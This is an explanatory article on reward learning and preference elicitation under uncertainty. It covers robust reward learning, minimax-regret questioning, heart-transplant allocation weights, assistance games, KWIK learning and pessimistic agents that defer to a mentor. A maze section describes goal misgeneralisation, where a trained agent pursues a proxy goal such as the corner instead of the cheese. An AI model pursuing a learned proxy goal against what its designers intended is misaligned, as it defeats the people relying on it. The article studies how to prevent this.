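The algorithm therefore searches the feasible set twice, once for m and once for M. It returns their midpoint and reports half the distance between them as the guaranteed bound on the error.

The same calculation applies to the garage example. Suppose the robot needs to find 2L − P, which is how much more two letters are worth to the owner than one photograph.

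| What the owner has done | Possible values of 2L − P | Estimate | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −1 to 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Saved a photograph over one letter | −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Also saved three letters over a photograph | −0.33 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A computer can find m and M efficiently when there are too many states and actions to find them by hand. The difference between two policies is linear in the rewards, and the constraints that Rob-ReL accepts are linear or convex, so neither search can get stuck at a value that is only locally best. The algorithm takes small steps towards a lower (or higher) difference while adjusting a penalty for each constraint that the current reward function breaks.

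In practice the robot must also estimate the policies from recorded behaviour and explore the environments in which the experts gave their demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, with high probability, the true error exceeds the guarantee by at most a chosen margin, and that the data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies every constraint with some slack. This excludes an expert whom the feedback describes as exactly optimal, because the expert would have to outperform the best policy to leave any slack. Halving the slack quadruples the bound on the number of samples.

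### Alice on the road

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the algorithm with a simulated person, Alice, who values the objects on a three-lane road differently. Passing a ball is worth 0.7 to her, a triangle 0.2, a square 0.1 and an empty stretch nothing. The robot doesn't know these values, but has to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left, over five steps. Steering right succeeds 70 per cent of the time and steering left 60 per cent. The true difference is 0.39 in favour of steering right.

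The robot receives six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, three comparisons of paths and two comparisons of policies. The researchers generated all six to be consistent with Alice's values and gave each its own tolerance. For example, the demonstration could fall short of the best possible total by up to 1.

Across the feasible set, the difference between the policies runs from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore returns the midpoint, 0.2, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82. The actual error is 0.19. A robot that picked an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could be wrong by about 1.64 if its choice was at the top of the range and the truth was at the bottom.

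The range contains zero, so the evidence doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. The estimate is positive only because the range extends further above zero than below it, which doesn't make it likely that she prefers steering right. If the robot had to follow one of the two policies, steering right would still have the smaller worst-case loss, at most 0.62 compared with steering left, while steering left could lose 1.02 compared with steering right.

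A better guarantee also doesn't mean a more accurate estimate. A robot that guessed the true value, 0.39, could only guarantee an error of at most 1.01, because the evidence also allowed a true value of −0.62. The example has only three unknown values, and for simplicity the researchers gave the algorithm the exact policies and the exact behaviour of the road. It shows how the calculation works but doesn't test how well the method would do with real people.

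The halving from 1.64 to 0.82 is the most the method can achieve for any loss that works like a distance. If two candidates are 1.64 apart, no answer can be closer than 0.82 to both. The gain can be much larger for planning losses, which don't work like distances. For example, the robot that copied the expert reduced its worst loss from the largest possible to zero.

### A reward function that the evidence rules out

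Sometimes the robot has to hand over a reward function for another program to plan with. Lazzati and Metelli showed that the safest choice may then lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the set contains two reward functions and everything between them:

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A planner that receives the first reward function picks A and loses 1 if the second is true, and a planner that receives the second picks B and loses 1 if the first is true. Action C never loses more than 0.5. But no mixture of the two reward functions makes C the single best action, because A or B is always worth at least 0.5. The robot can get the planner to choose C only by giving it a reward function that the robot knows is false.

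This is less odd than it sounds, because the robot is giving the planner an instruction, not describing what the person wants. The same thing can happen when the goal is to estimate each reward as accurately as possible. In another of the paper's examples, three rewards each lie between −1 and 1, and the evidence shows that they add up to at least 1. Estimating 0 for all three minimizes the largest possible error, but those estimates add up to 0, which contradicts the evidence. Anyone who reads such an output as a description of the person's values will be misled.

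### When a constraint is wrong

The guarantees hold only if the true reward function is in the feasible set, and a single mistaken choice can exclude it. Suppose a letter is really worth L = 0.9 to the garage owner and a photograph P = 0.7, so 2L − P is 1.1. The owner saved the photograph over the letter by mistake, so the robot concludes that P ≥ L and that 2L − P is at most 1. It returns 0.33 for 2L − P with a guaranteed error of at most 0.67, but the actual error is 0.77. If the owner's mistakes had contradicted each other, the feasible set might have become empty, which would have shown the robot that something was wrong. Here many reward functions still fit the owner's choices, so the robot has no sign of the mistake.

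Such mistakes can be common. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, an owner with these values would save the photograph 45 per cent of the time.

A designer can loosen the constraints. If the robot allows each choice to be worse than the alternative by up to 0.3, the range for 2L − P becomes −0.53 to 1.3, which includes the true value, but the guaranteed error rises from 0.67 to 0.92. Lazzati and Metelli explain that, in general, a tighter constraint lowers the error the robot can calculate but may add an error it can't. They recommend collecting more feedback where possible. Otherwise, a designer can tighten the constraints as far as seems realistic, and must accept that some questions can't be answered well enough.

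Kim and colleagues face the same problem, since they assume that the declared shortfalls don't exclude any of the reward functions they are looking for. Someone has to supply those limits, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the robot can't learn from behaviour alone how badly people choose.

Replacing constraints with probabilities doesn't always help. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which two likelihood-based methods stay wrong by a fixed amount, even as the error bound for the constraint method shrinks towards zero. One reason is that such methods tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, whether or not it is best. But both methods return a single best-fitting reward function, so the result doesn't show that a full Bayesian posterior would fail the same way.

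### Likely and unlikely reward functions

Rob-ReL's answer depends only on the two ends of the range. In the garage, 2L − P reaches 1 only if letters and photographs both have the highest value allowed. It reaches −0.33 only if a photograph has the highest value and a letter is worth exactly a third as much. The robot would give the same answer even if it had met a thousand other owners and none of them had values like these.

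In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli themselves write that worst-case methods can be too conservative, and that finding the worst-case plan for a new environment is generally computationally hard, unlike the two searches in Rob-ReL. The method also needs a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise every plan could have an infinite loss. It is unclear how the choice of limit biases the result. If the garage rewards could run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the owner's same two choices would leave a range of −0.67 to 2, and the guaranteed error would double.

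A Bayesian would keep the owner's two choices as evidence but average over the remaining reward functions. With a flat prior over L and P, the expected value of 2L − P is 0.22, and the probability that two letters are worth more than a photograph is 0.75. Unlike the interval, these figures give the robot a reason to favor the two letters. A Bayesian robot can also allow for mistakes in the owner's choices.

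But the 0.75 comes partly from the prior, and whether that prior is flat depends on how the owner's values are described. If the robot instead spreads its probability evenly over how many letters a photograph is worth, from one to three, the answer is 0.5.

Lazzati and Metelli found a related problem with the flat prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggested. The prior can favour some behaviours over others before the robot has observed any. Suppose an expert can enter a room with two tasks or a room with one, and only the tasks carry rewards. Under the flat prior, the most valuable task has a two-thirds chance of being in the two-task room, so the robot starts out expecting the expert to go there.

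Their fix is to choose limits on the rewards that make every policy equally likely to be optimal in the environment where the expert was observed. For an optimal expert, the average reward function then gives 1 to the action the expert took in each state the expert visited, and 0 to the other actions in that state. In the paper's simulations, a robot that planned with this average mostly repeated the expert's actions, even in a grid where each arrow moved it in the opposite direction. Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that people's values follow this prior, and call it a mathematical tool for compromising between optimism and caution.

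The Bayesian reply is therefore strongest when the prior comes from evidence, such as records of how other owners valued their letters and photographs, and the robot has a tested model of how often people choose badly. A robot with both would discard useful information if it considered only the ends of the range. If it has neither, its 0.75 reflects how the designer chose to describe the problem. The range from −0.33 to 1 is then a more accurate account of what the robot has learned, if the owner's choices weren't mistakes.

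## Minimax regret and the questions that reduce it

A machine that can talk to the person doesn't have to accept a large guaranteed loss. It can ask a question, and the answer removes some of the reward functions that still fit the evidence. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, used minimax regret both to choose a recommendation and to choose the questions. The method works in a loop:

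1. Apply minimax regret to the feasible set to pick an option.
2. If that option's largest regret is within a set tolerance, recommend the option and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask a question that could lower the regret, use the answer to shrink the feasible set, and start again.

Suppose the garage owner puts an unknown weight w, between 0 and 1, on keepsakes and 1 − w on floor space. Keeping every paper (A) is worth 10w, throwing every paper out (B) is worth 10(1 − w), and scanning the papers before recycling them (C) is worth 6 whatever w is.

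| The owner's answers | Possible w | Largest regret of A | Of B | Of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | C |
| Prefers A to C | 0.6 to 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | A |
| Prefers C to A | 0 to 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | B |
| Prefers C to A, then B to C | 0 to 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | B |
| Prefers C to A, then C to B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | C |

If the owner prefers A to C, the robot can stop after one question, although w could still be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If the owner prefers C to A, the robot's choice moves from C to B, even though the owner has just favored C, because C could still lose 4 if w is 0, while B can now lose at most 2. Asking whether the owner prefers B or C then determines which to choose.

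The best first question depends on the tolerance. Asking the owner to compare A with B splits the range at 0.5, and either answer leaves an option that can lose at most 1. A robot with a tolerance of 1 should start there, because comparing A with C could leave a loss of up to 2. A robot with a tolerance of 0 always needs two questions if it starts with A and B, but sometimes needs only one if it starts with A and C.

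A Bayesian with a uniform prior over w also starts with C, which is worth 6, while A and B each have an expected value of 5. Asking the owner to compare A with B would raise the expected value to 7.5, and asking for a comparison of A with C would raise it to 7.4. After the comparison of A with B, a second question would add only 0.1 on average. The Bayesian therefore stops there if another question would burden the owner by more than 0.1, while the minimax-regret robot still faces a possible loss of 1.

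The two can also choose differently before any question is asked. If C were worth only 4.5, the Bayesian would pick A or B, but minimax regret would still pick C, because its largest possible regret, 5.5, is the smallest. Now suppose C is worth 6 again, and records of other owners give an 80 per cent chance that w is 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.1. A Bayesian who can't ask questions chooses A, which has an expected value of 7.4. If w turns out to be 0.1, the regret from choosing A is 8, whereas the regret from choosing C is never more than 4.

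Boutilier and colleagues report that several of their methods for choosing questions needed few questions and ran fast enough to use in a live conversation. *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, compares several rules of thumb with an algorithm that provably reduces regret quickly. In practice, the rules of thumb found optimal or nearly optimal products with far fewer questions than the algorithm.

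### Plans with many steps

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to plans in which each action affects what the machine can do next. People find it hard to write down rewards for such problems because they have to turn their preferences into exact numbers for every action in every state. They may also confuse how good a state is in itself with how good the states it leads to are.

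If f stands for the same action frequencies that BROIL uses to describe a policy, the policy's value under a reward function r is r·f. The machine looks for

min over f of max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)

Under minimax regret, an adversary picks a reward function r from those that fit the evidence, and a rival policy g, to make the gap between g's score and the machine's score under r as large as possible. If that gap is 4, no policy can beat the machine's choice by more than 4, whichever of these reward functions is true. Regan and Boutilier prefer this rule to maximin because a low score counts against a policy only if another policy would have scored better under the same reward function.

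Minimax regret is harder to calculate than maximin, which a planner can work out one step at a time. Calculating regret that way would let the adversary change the reward function between steps. The lava robot did well with a worst case of that kind, but Regan and Boutilier think it gives the adversary too much power. Their program starts with a short list of adversary moves and finds the best policy against them. It then searches for a move outside the list that would cause more regret, adds it to the list, and repeats until no such move exists.

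The list usually stays short, but each search is slow because it has a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the search faster, but the program might then never converge, and it may underestimate the policy's maximum regret.

The questions have the form "is this reward at least b?", where b lies between the known limits. A yes raises the lower limit to b, and a no lowers the upper limit to b. The person doesn't have to name a number, because the question can be posed as a choice involving a gamble. If 0 is the worst outcome and 10 the best, asking whether a reward is at least 6 means asking whether the person would prefer it to a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. The questions cover only rewards that could reduce the regret, and the rest can stay vague. In experiments, the program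 found nearly optimal policies from a very imprecise reward function.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

The United States is reviewing how it allocates donor hearts. Surveys on organ allocation commonly ask which of two patients should come first, or which attribute of a patient should count for more. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems. In one comparison, the second system gained more years of life per heart than the first (10.4 versus 9.7) and more of the patients still waiting survived the year, but fewer patients from disadvantaged areas received transplants.

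The researchers scored each system by a weighted sum of six outcomes and tried to learn each person's weights. They chose a weighted sum because, with less restrictive models, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

Their algorithm has two phases. The first takes up to 30 questions. For each question, the algorithm finds a central point among all the weights that fit the answers so far, and the person compares two systems that are equally good by those central weights. Either answer rules out part of the set on one side of the centre. The second phase works through a fine grid of millions of candidate weights. The person's answers rank a small sample of candidates, and the algorithm discards every other candidate that can't be the best given this ranking and the earlier answers. If the person's answers fit a weighted sum, the final estimate is within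 0.05 of the true weights, with both scaled to length 1.

Estimating the weights can take more questions than minimax regret, but the estimates remain useful when the options change. The set of possible allocation policies changes with medical practice and the supply of hearts, and a regret guarantee for one set doesn't carry over to another. In the garage example, once the owner says they prefer A to C, the robot has no regret and knows that w is between 0.6 and 1. If a neighbour then offers free storage, worth 8 whatever w is, choosing either A or the storage could lose 2, so the robot has to ask again. If it had estimated w to within 0.05, it could choose between them with a loss of at most 0.5. Zilberstein and colleagues also wanted weights that they could average across people.

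In simulations, the algorithm needed fewer questions than a minimax-regret method that Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields devised for auctions in 2004. However, the comparison required every method to recover the full set of weights. To reach a distance of 0.05, the minimax-regret method had to reduce its regret to 0.00125 over all conceivable outcomes. The result therefore doesn't show that the minimax-regret method would need more questions to find one good policy.

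The study recruited people from academic communities. Twenty-six finished, after about 40 questions on average, and more than half of them had doctorates. Another 22 gave up, typically early on, and are excluded from the analysis. Those who finished then answered ten more questions each, chosen at random, and their estimated weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers. This rises to 91.2 per cent if a prediction also counts as right when the weights put the rejected system ahead by no more than 0.1, so most of the errors were on questions where the two systems scored almost the same. Language models that read people's earlier answers and written explanations did no better: for the 13 people who gave explanations, the weights predicted 82.3 per cent of answers and the best language-model method 79.2 per cent.

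On average, people gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, and 0.12 or less to each of the other four outcomes. The researchers trained an allocation policy on records from January to March 2019 to maximise the weighted sum, and tested it in a simulation of the rest of that year. In the table, hard-to-match patients are those with blood type O or with antibodies that rule out many donors. The last row compares each policy's score with that of a planner who knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive.

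| | Current policy | Most life years gained | Trained on the average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Average distance in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score relative to perfect foresight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement over the current policy is possible without the 40 questions. A policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years, and ignores the other five outcomes, reaches 0.92. The elicited weights add 0.03, mainly through more transplants for disadvantaged patients. Averaging the weights also obscures disagreement, since the weight on hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

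### An assistant without a prior

In the basic assistance game, the person's preference stays the same, and both players know the prior it was drawn from. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference change every round and assumes no prior. In each of T rounds, the person acts on their current preference, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant learns what the reward was, but not what it would have been for another response. This feedback provides some of the information that the prior provided in the basic game. Assuming the assistant always gets it is a strong assumption, because people don't usually score every action an assistant takes.

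Regret here compares the players with a fixed pair of policies. The person's policy turns each preference into an action, and the assistant's turns each action into a response, so together they work like a code. With α between 0 and 1,

assistance regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned)

The paper gives algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), so regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the players earn at least 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The bound improves to T^(1/2) if the players agree beforehand on a dictionary that lets the person use a series of actions to tell the assistant its new policy. With 10,000 times as many rounds, the first bound on regret per round falls by a factor of 10 and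 the second by a factor of 100.

To coordinate, the person's algorithm computes a good code for both players but rarely changes it. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the person can take, and these learners adapt quickly when the code changes. The guarantee therefore covers a person who follows the prescribed algorithm, which few people would do.

The 63 per cent comes from a limit on computation. Suppose the person has only five signals, and each of the assistant's many possible responses satisfies some of the person's possible wishes. Designing the best code then means picking the five responses that together satisfy the most wishes. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best answer is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient learning algorithm can beat this fraction either, unless RP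 = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The results also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and the assistant earns 1 for guessing the preference and 0 otherwise. A fixed code can communicate the two most frequent preferences correctly, so the best one in hindsight earns an average of at least 2/3 per round. But an adversary who picks each preference after studying the earlier rounds can find one that the players will communicate correctly with probability at most 1/2. With α = 1, their regret over T rounds is then at least T/6. A real owner's wishes may well change in response to what the assistant has done, though seldom in the most damaging way possible.

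### Mazes that fit two goals

Researchers can also use minimax regret to choose what an agent trains on. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in simulated mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner then earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn the wrong goal. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation if the mouse later runs expertly to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether an adversary that picks high-regret mazes can prevent this. Unlike the adversary in elicitation, which varies the reward function, this one varies only the maze.

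A maze is distinguishing if a mouse that pursues the wrong goal there loses reward. Suppose total reward in a maze runs from 0 to 1, and training stops once the mouse's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If at most 1 per cent of the mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner can pass, because it loses at most 0.01 on average. Under minimax regret, the adversary would show this mouse only distinguishing mazes. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have no regret in any maze, so the minimum for largest regret is zero. A mouse whose largest regret is within 0.01 of that minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 on average in any mixture of mazes.

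A maximin adversary doesn't offer the same protection. If it finds a maze in which walls cut off the cheese, every policy scores 0 there, and the mouse learns nothing about its goal. Regret in that maze is also 0, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses a different maze.

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In one, the wrong goal was the corner, and in another it was a dish on which the cheese usually sat. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from none to 10 per cent, and also trained on distinguishing mazes alone for reference. They tested each mouse on 256 distinguishing mazes.

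The baseline, domain randomisation, draws training mazes from a fixed distribution. It taught the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10 per cent of the training mazes were distinguishing, and in the dish mazes until about 1 per cent were. Two other methods approximate the minimax-regret adversary. One, a form of prioritised level replay, stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small changes to the stored mazes. When 1 per cent of the training mazes were distinguishing, both methods taught the mouse to go for the cheese in the corner mazes, but the baseline did not.

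Both depend on an estimate of regret, which requires knowing how well the mouse could have done. The researchers tried computing the best possible score exactly, with a program that solves each maze, and approximating it with the best score the mouse had reached in that maze. With the exact score, ACCEL trained the mouse to pursue the right goal in all three kinds of maze, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. It did worse than domain randomisation in the key mazes when it used the approximation. A mouse seldom gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so its best score so far can be well below what is possible, and the adversary then misses the mazes that matter most. Programs can compute the exact score for small mazes but not for most real tasks.

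The adversary also needs a way to find distinguishing mazes. When the training distribution contained none, the methods could not introduce any by replaying mazes or by making edits that never turned an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is correct in the distinguishing mazes, even if these are rare. A designer who never thought about such cases may have got the reward wrong there, as Alice did with lava, and training on them would then teach the mistake more thoroughly. The researchers suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in those cases and reward cautious behaviour.

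## Agents that keep each hypothesis until evidence rules it out

If the mouse in the mazes had kept both possible goals, the corner and the cheese, it could have noticed when a maze put them in different places and asked which to pursue. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification. A system should detect when its training data fit more than one idea of what people want, and ask a person only then.

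They illustrate this with an old story, possibly a fable, about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the photographs of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system would have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on a cloudy day and asked about one.

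The system's choice of question also matters. In Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a network that already relies on brightness shows its user random patterns of middling brightness. The user has no idea what is going on and answers "not a tank" each time, so the network learns only that a tank picture has to be very bright. It would have been more helpful to ask which of several plausible ideas the user had in mind. A commenter on the article objects that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about these ideas, so the hard part is getting it to act on that prediction. The reply is that a system still learning what a user is, and what the user wants, can't rely on a finished model of the user.

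### Knows what it knows

Taylor and colleagues started from a framework called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows". Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) present it as a game in *Knows What It Knows*. An opponent picks the true hypothesis from the learner's hypothesis class, then presents cases one at a time. For each case, the learner either predicts the answer or replies "I don't know" and sees the answer. The learner loses if any prediction misses by more than a set tolerance. It must win with high probability, and there must be a limit on how many times it can reply "I don't know".

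A KWIK learner predicts only when all its surviving hypotheses agree to within the tolerance. In the tank story, one hypothesis is that the user cares about the type of tank, and another is that they care about brightness. The two disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks instead of predicting.

The guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the cases, so new cases don't have to resemble old ones. Most guarantees in machine learning depend on that resemblance. They would no longer hold if the Soviets learned about the classifier and began disguising their tanks, or if a robot's own actions affected what it saw next, which is the situation Li and colleagues had in mind.

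If there are finitely many hypotheses and the answers contain no errors, the learner can keep a list of the hypotheses. Whenever those remaining imply different answers for a case, the learner asks about that case and crosses off every hypothesis that doesn't match the answer. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of N needs at most N − 1 questions.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar owner wants to predict which groups of customers will fight. One customer starts fights and another prevents them. With ten customers, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner never needs more than 89 questions. An owner who memorised the outcome for each group might need 1,024.

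The list of hypotheses can even be infinite if it has enough structure. Suppose the value of a box of papers is a weighted sum of what it contains. If the owner says that a letter is worth 2 and that a letter and a photograph together are worth 5, the robot can work out that a photograph is worth 3. It can also detect that it doesn't yet have enough information to value a map. If there are d kinds of paper and the owner's answers are exact, the robot never needs to ask more than d questions.

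The agent has to ask more questions when answers are noisy. Li and colleagues' method needs about 185 yes-or-no answers to learn a single probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. For weighted sums, their bound on the number of questions grows with the cube of d instead of with d.

### Questions or errors

Suppose the garage holds 1,000 papers, exactly one of which is a keepsake. The robot has one hypothesis for each paper and picks the papers up one at a time. Until it finds the keepsake, one surviving hypothesis always implies that the paper in its hand should be saved, and the others imply that it shouldn't. A KWIK learner therefore asks about each paper until it has identified the keepsake, which may take 999 questions. A robot that follows the majority of its hypotheses asks nothing and bins each paper in turn, so its only error is binning the keepsake.

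For other sets of yes-or-no hypotheses, the majority can be wrong more than once. Each error removes at least half the remaining hypotheses, so a list of 1,000 allows at most nine errors. This limit assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every prediction, as it does in Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum's *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. That assumption may not hold in a home, where an owner may not discover for years that a keepsake is missing.

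Sayedi and colleagues also studied learners that may make a few errors. Suppose the robot may make one error. It follows the majority if fewer than 32 of its hypotheses disagree, and otherwise it asks. Each question then removes at least 32 hypotheses, so the robot asks at most 31 questions before its first error. After that error, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and it can avoid another error by asking at most 30 more questions. Choosing the threshold more carefully lowers the maximum total from about 60 questions to about 45.

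| Errors allowed | Questions that are always enough, for 1,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | About 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 9 | 0 |

The exchange is attractive if an error is a few times as bad as a question. It is much less attractive if the robot's one error could destroy something the owner can't replace. Taylor and colleagues had such cases in mind when they looked for guarantees of no significant mistakes.

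### A grain of truth

KWIK learning needs one hypothesis on the list to be correct. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from 2016 by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a Bayesian alternative with a different requirement. Write Q for the system's prior and P for the correct prior, which nobody knows. For some fixed number k, every hypothesis f must satisfy

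Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

The system's prior Q can then be badly wrong, but it must give each hypothesis at least a fixed fraction, 1/k, of its weight under the correct prior P. This grain-of-truth condition means that Q is a mixture of P, with weight 1/k, and some other distribution, with the remaining weight.

Suppose the keepsake hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 under the correct prior and k is 100, so its probability under the robot's prior is at least 0.002. With β = 1, a robot with the correct prior needs two kept letters to raise the hypothesis's probability above one half, while a robot that starts at 0.002 needs seven. The probability of any series of answers under Q is at least 1/k of its probability under P, so using Q instead of P adds at most log k to the robot's total log loss in predicting the answers.

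However, a robot can do a lot of damage during those five extra letters, and a limit on the total loss doesn't prevent one disastrous action. The talk reports initial results in which a system could do fairly well and avoid catastrophes in some settings, such as when it predicts one answer at a time and sees the right answer after each prediction. It presents the work as unfinished.

The designer does not have to single out one hypothesis as correct in advance, but must still include every hypothesis to which P gives any weight. If the designer leaves out such a hypothesis f, then Q(f) is zero and no value of k satisfies the inequality.

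### Planning for the worst plausible world

A KWIK learner decides when to answer, but a robot also has to act. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that acts on the hypotheses it can't yet dismiss. Each hypothesis is a world-model that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward, between 0 and 1, it will receive after any history of actions. The agent sees its rewards rather than inferring them from someone's behaviour, but its world-models can predict different rewards for actions it has never tried.

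At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β (unrelated to the β of the noisily rational model). It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

Suppose the garage robot has three world-models. In the first, the owner wants space; in the second, the letters are keepsakes; and in the third, some of the other papers are tax records the owner will need.

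| World-model | Posterior | Bin everything | Save only the letters | Box everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.70 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Keepsakes | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tax records | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.5, the agent considers only the first model and bins everything. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two. The worst cases are then 0.1 for binning everything, 0.7 for saving only the letters and 0.4 for boxing everything, so it saves the letters. With β = 0.99, it considers all three models, the worst case for saving only the letters falls to 0.2, and it boxes everything. A larger β therefore makes the agent more cautious, because even a model it thinks unlikely can lead it to reject a plan.

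An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, who can choose an action on its behalf. The agent learns a model of the mentor the same way it learns about the world. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if this figure exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case figure is zero.

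If the robot expects 0.4 at worst from boxing everything, and the draw suggests that the mentor would get 0.8, the gap is 0.4. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the robot therefore defers with probability 0.2. Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to zero.

The mentor acts instead of supervising. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person might not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions in time to stop it, even if they would never have carried it out themselves. In this respect the design requires less of the person than an off switch does.

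### Respecting precedent

The main safety theorem shows that if an event in a broad class has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, every observation is equally likely under both models, so the twin's posterior stays at a constant fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the selected models, so any plan that causes E at the next step has a worst case of zero. The agent prefers any plan with a better worst case, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor.

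Let w be the prior probability of the true world-model. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the agent needs a β of 0.9999995 to keep this figure to 5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose many actions first, then using the resulting posterior as the agent's prior. If w rises to 0.5, a β of 0.99975 is enough.

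The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. A robot that has never seen anyone find a banknote among old papers may avoid finding one, as the lava robot avoided pots of gold. The theorem stops covering an event once the mentor has set a precedent for it. If the mentor has binned one letter, the theorem no longer covers the event "someone bins a letter". It may still cover "someone bins a letter from the owner's grandmother", but only if the agent's class of world-models includes a twin for that event.

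A related result shows that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes unlikely ever to take an action that the mentor would never take. The agent can still behave differently from the mentor, however. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. At any level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

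### Why the truth stays on the list

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a lower bound on the probability the system gives the true hypothesis before it has enough evidence to recognise it. The bound holds however long the system runs. The paper's term for a hypothesis is "theory". A theory gives a probability for each observation and for harm, including when it is uncertain what people meant by "harm".

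Write p for the current probability of the true theory, t(z) for the probability that it gives to the next observation z, and q(z) for the average probability that all the theories give to z, weighted by the posterior. Bayes' rule changes p to

p′ = p × t(z) / q(z)

The observations come from the true theory, so each z occurs with probability t(z). The average value of 1/p′ is therefore

(1/p) × Σ t(z) × q(z) / t(z) = (1/p) × Σ q(z) ≤ 1/p

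The sum includes only the observations that are possible under the true theory, so it can't exceed 1. The posterior probability of the true theory can fall, but the expected value of its reciprocal never rises.

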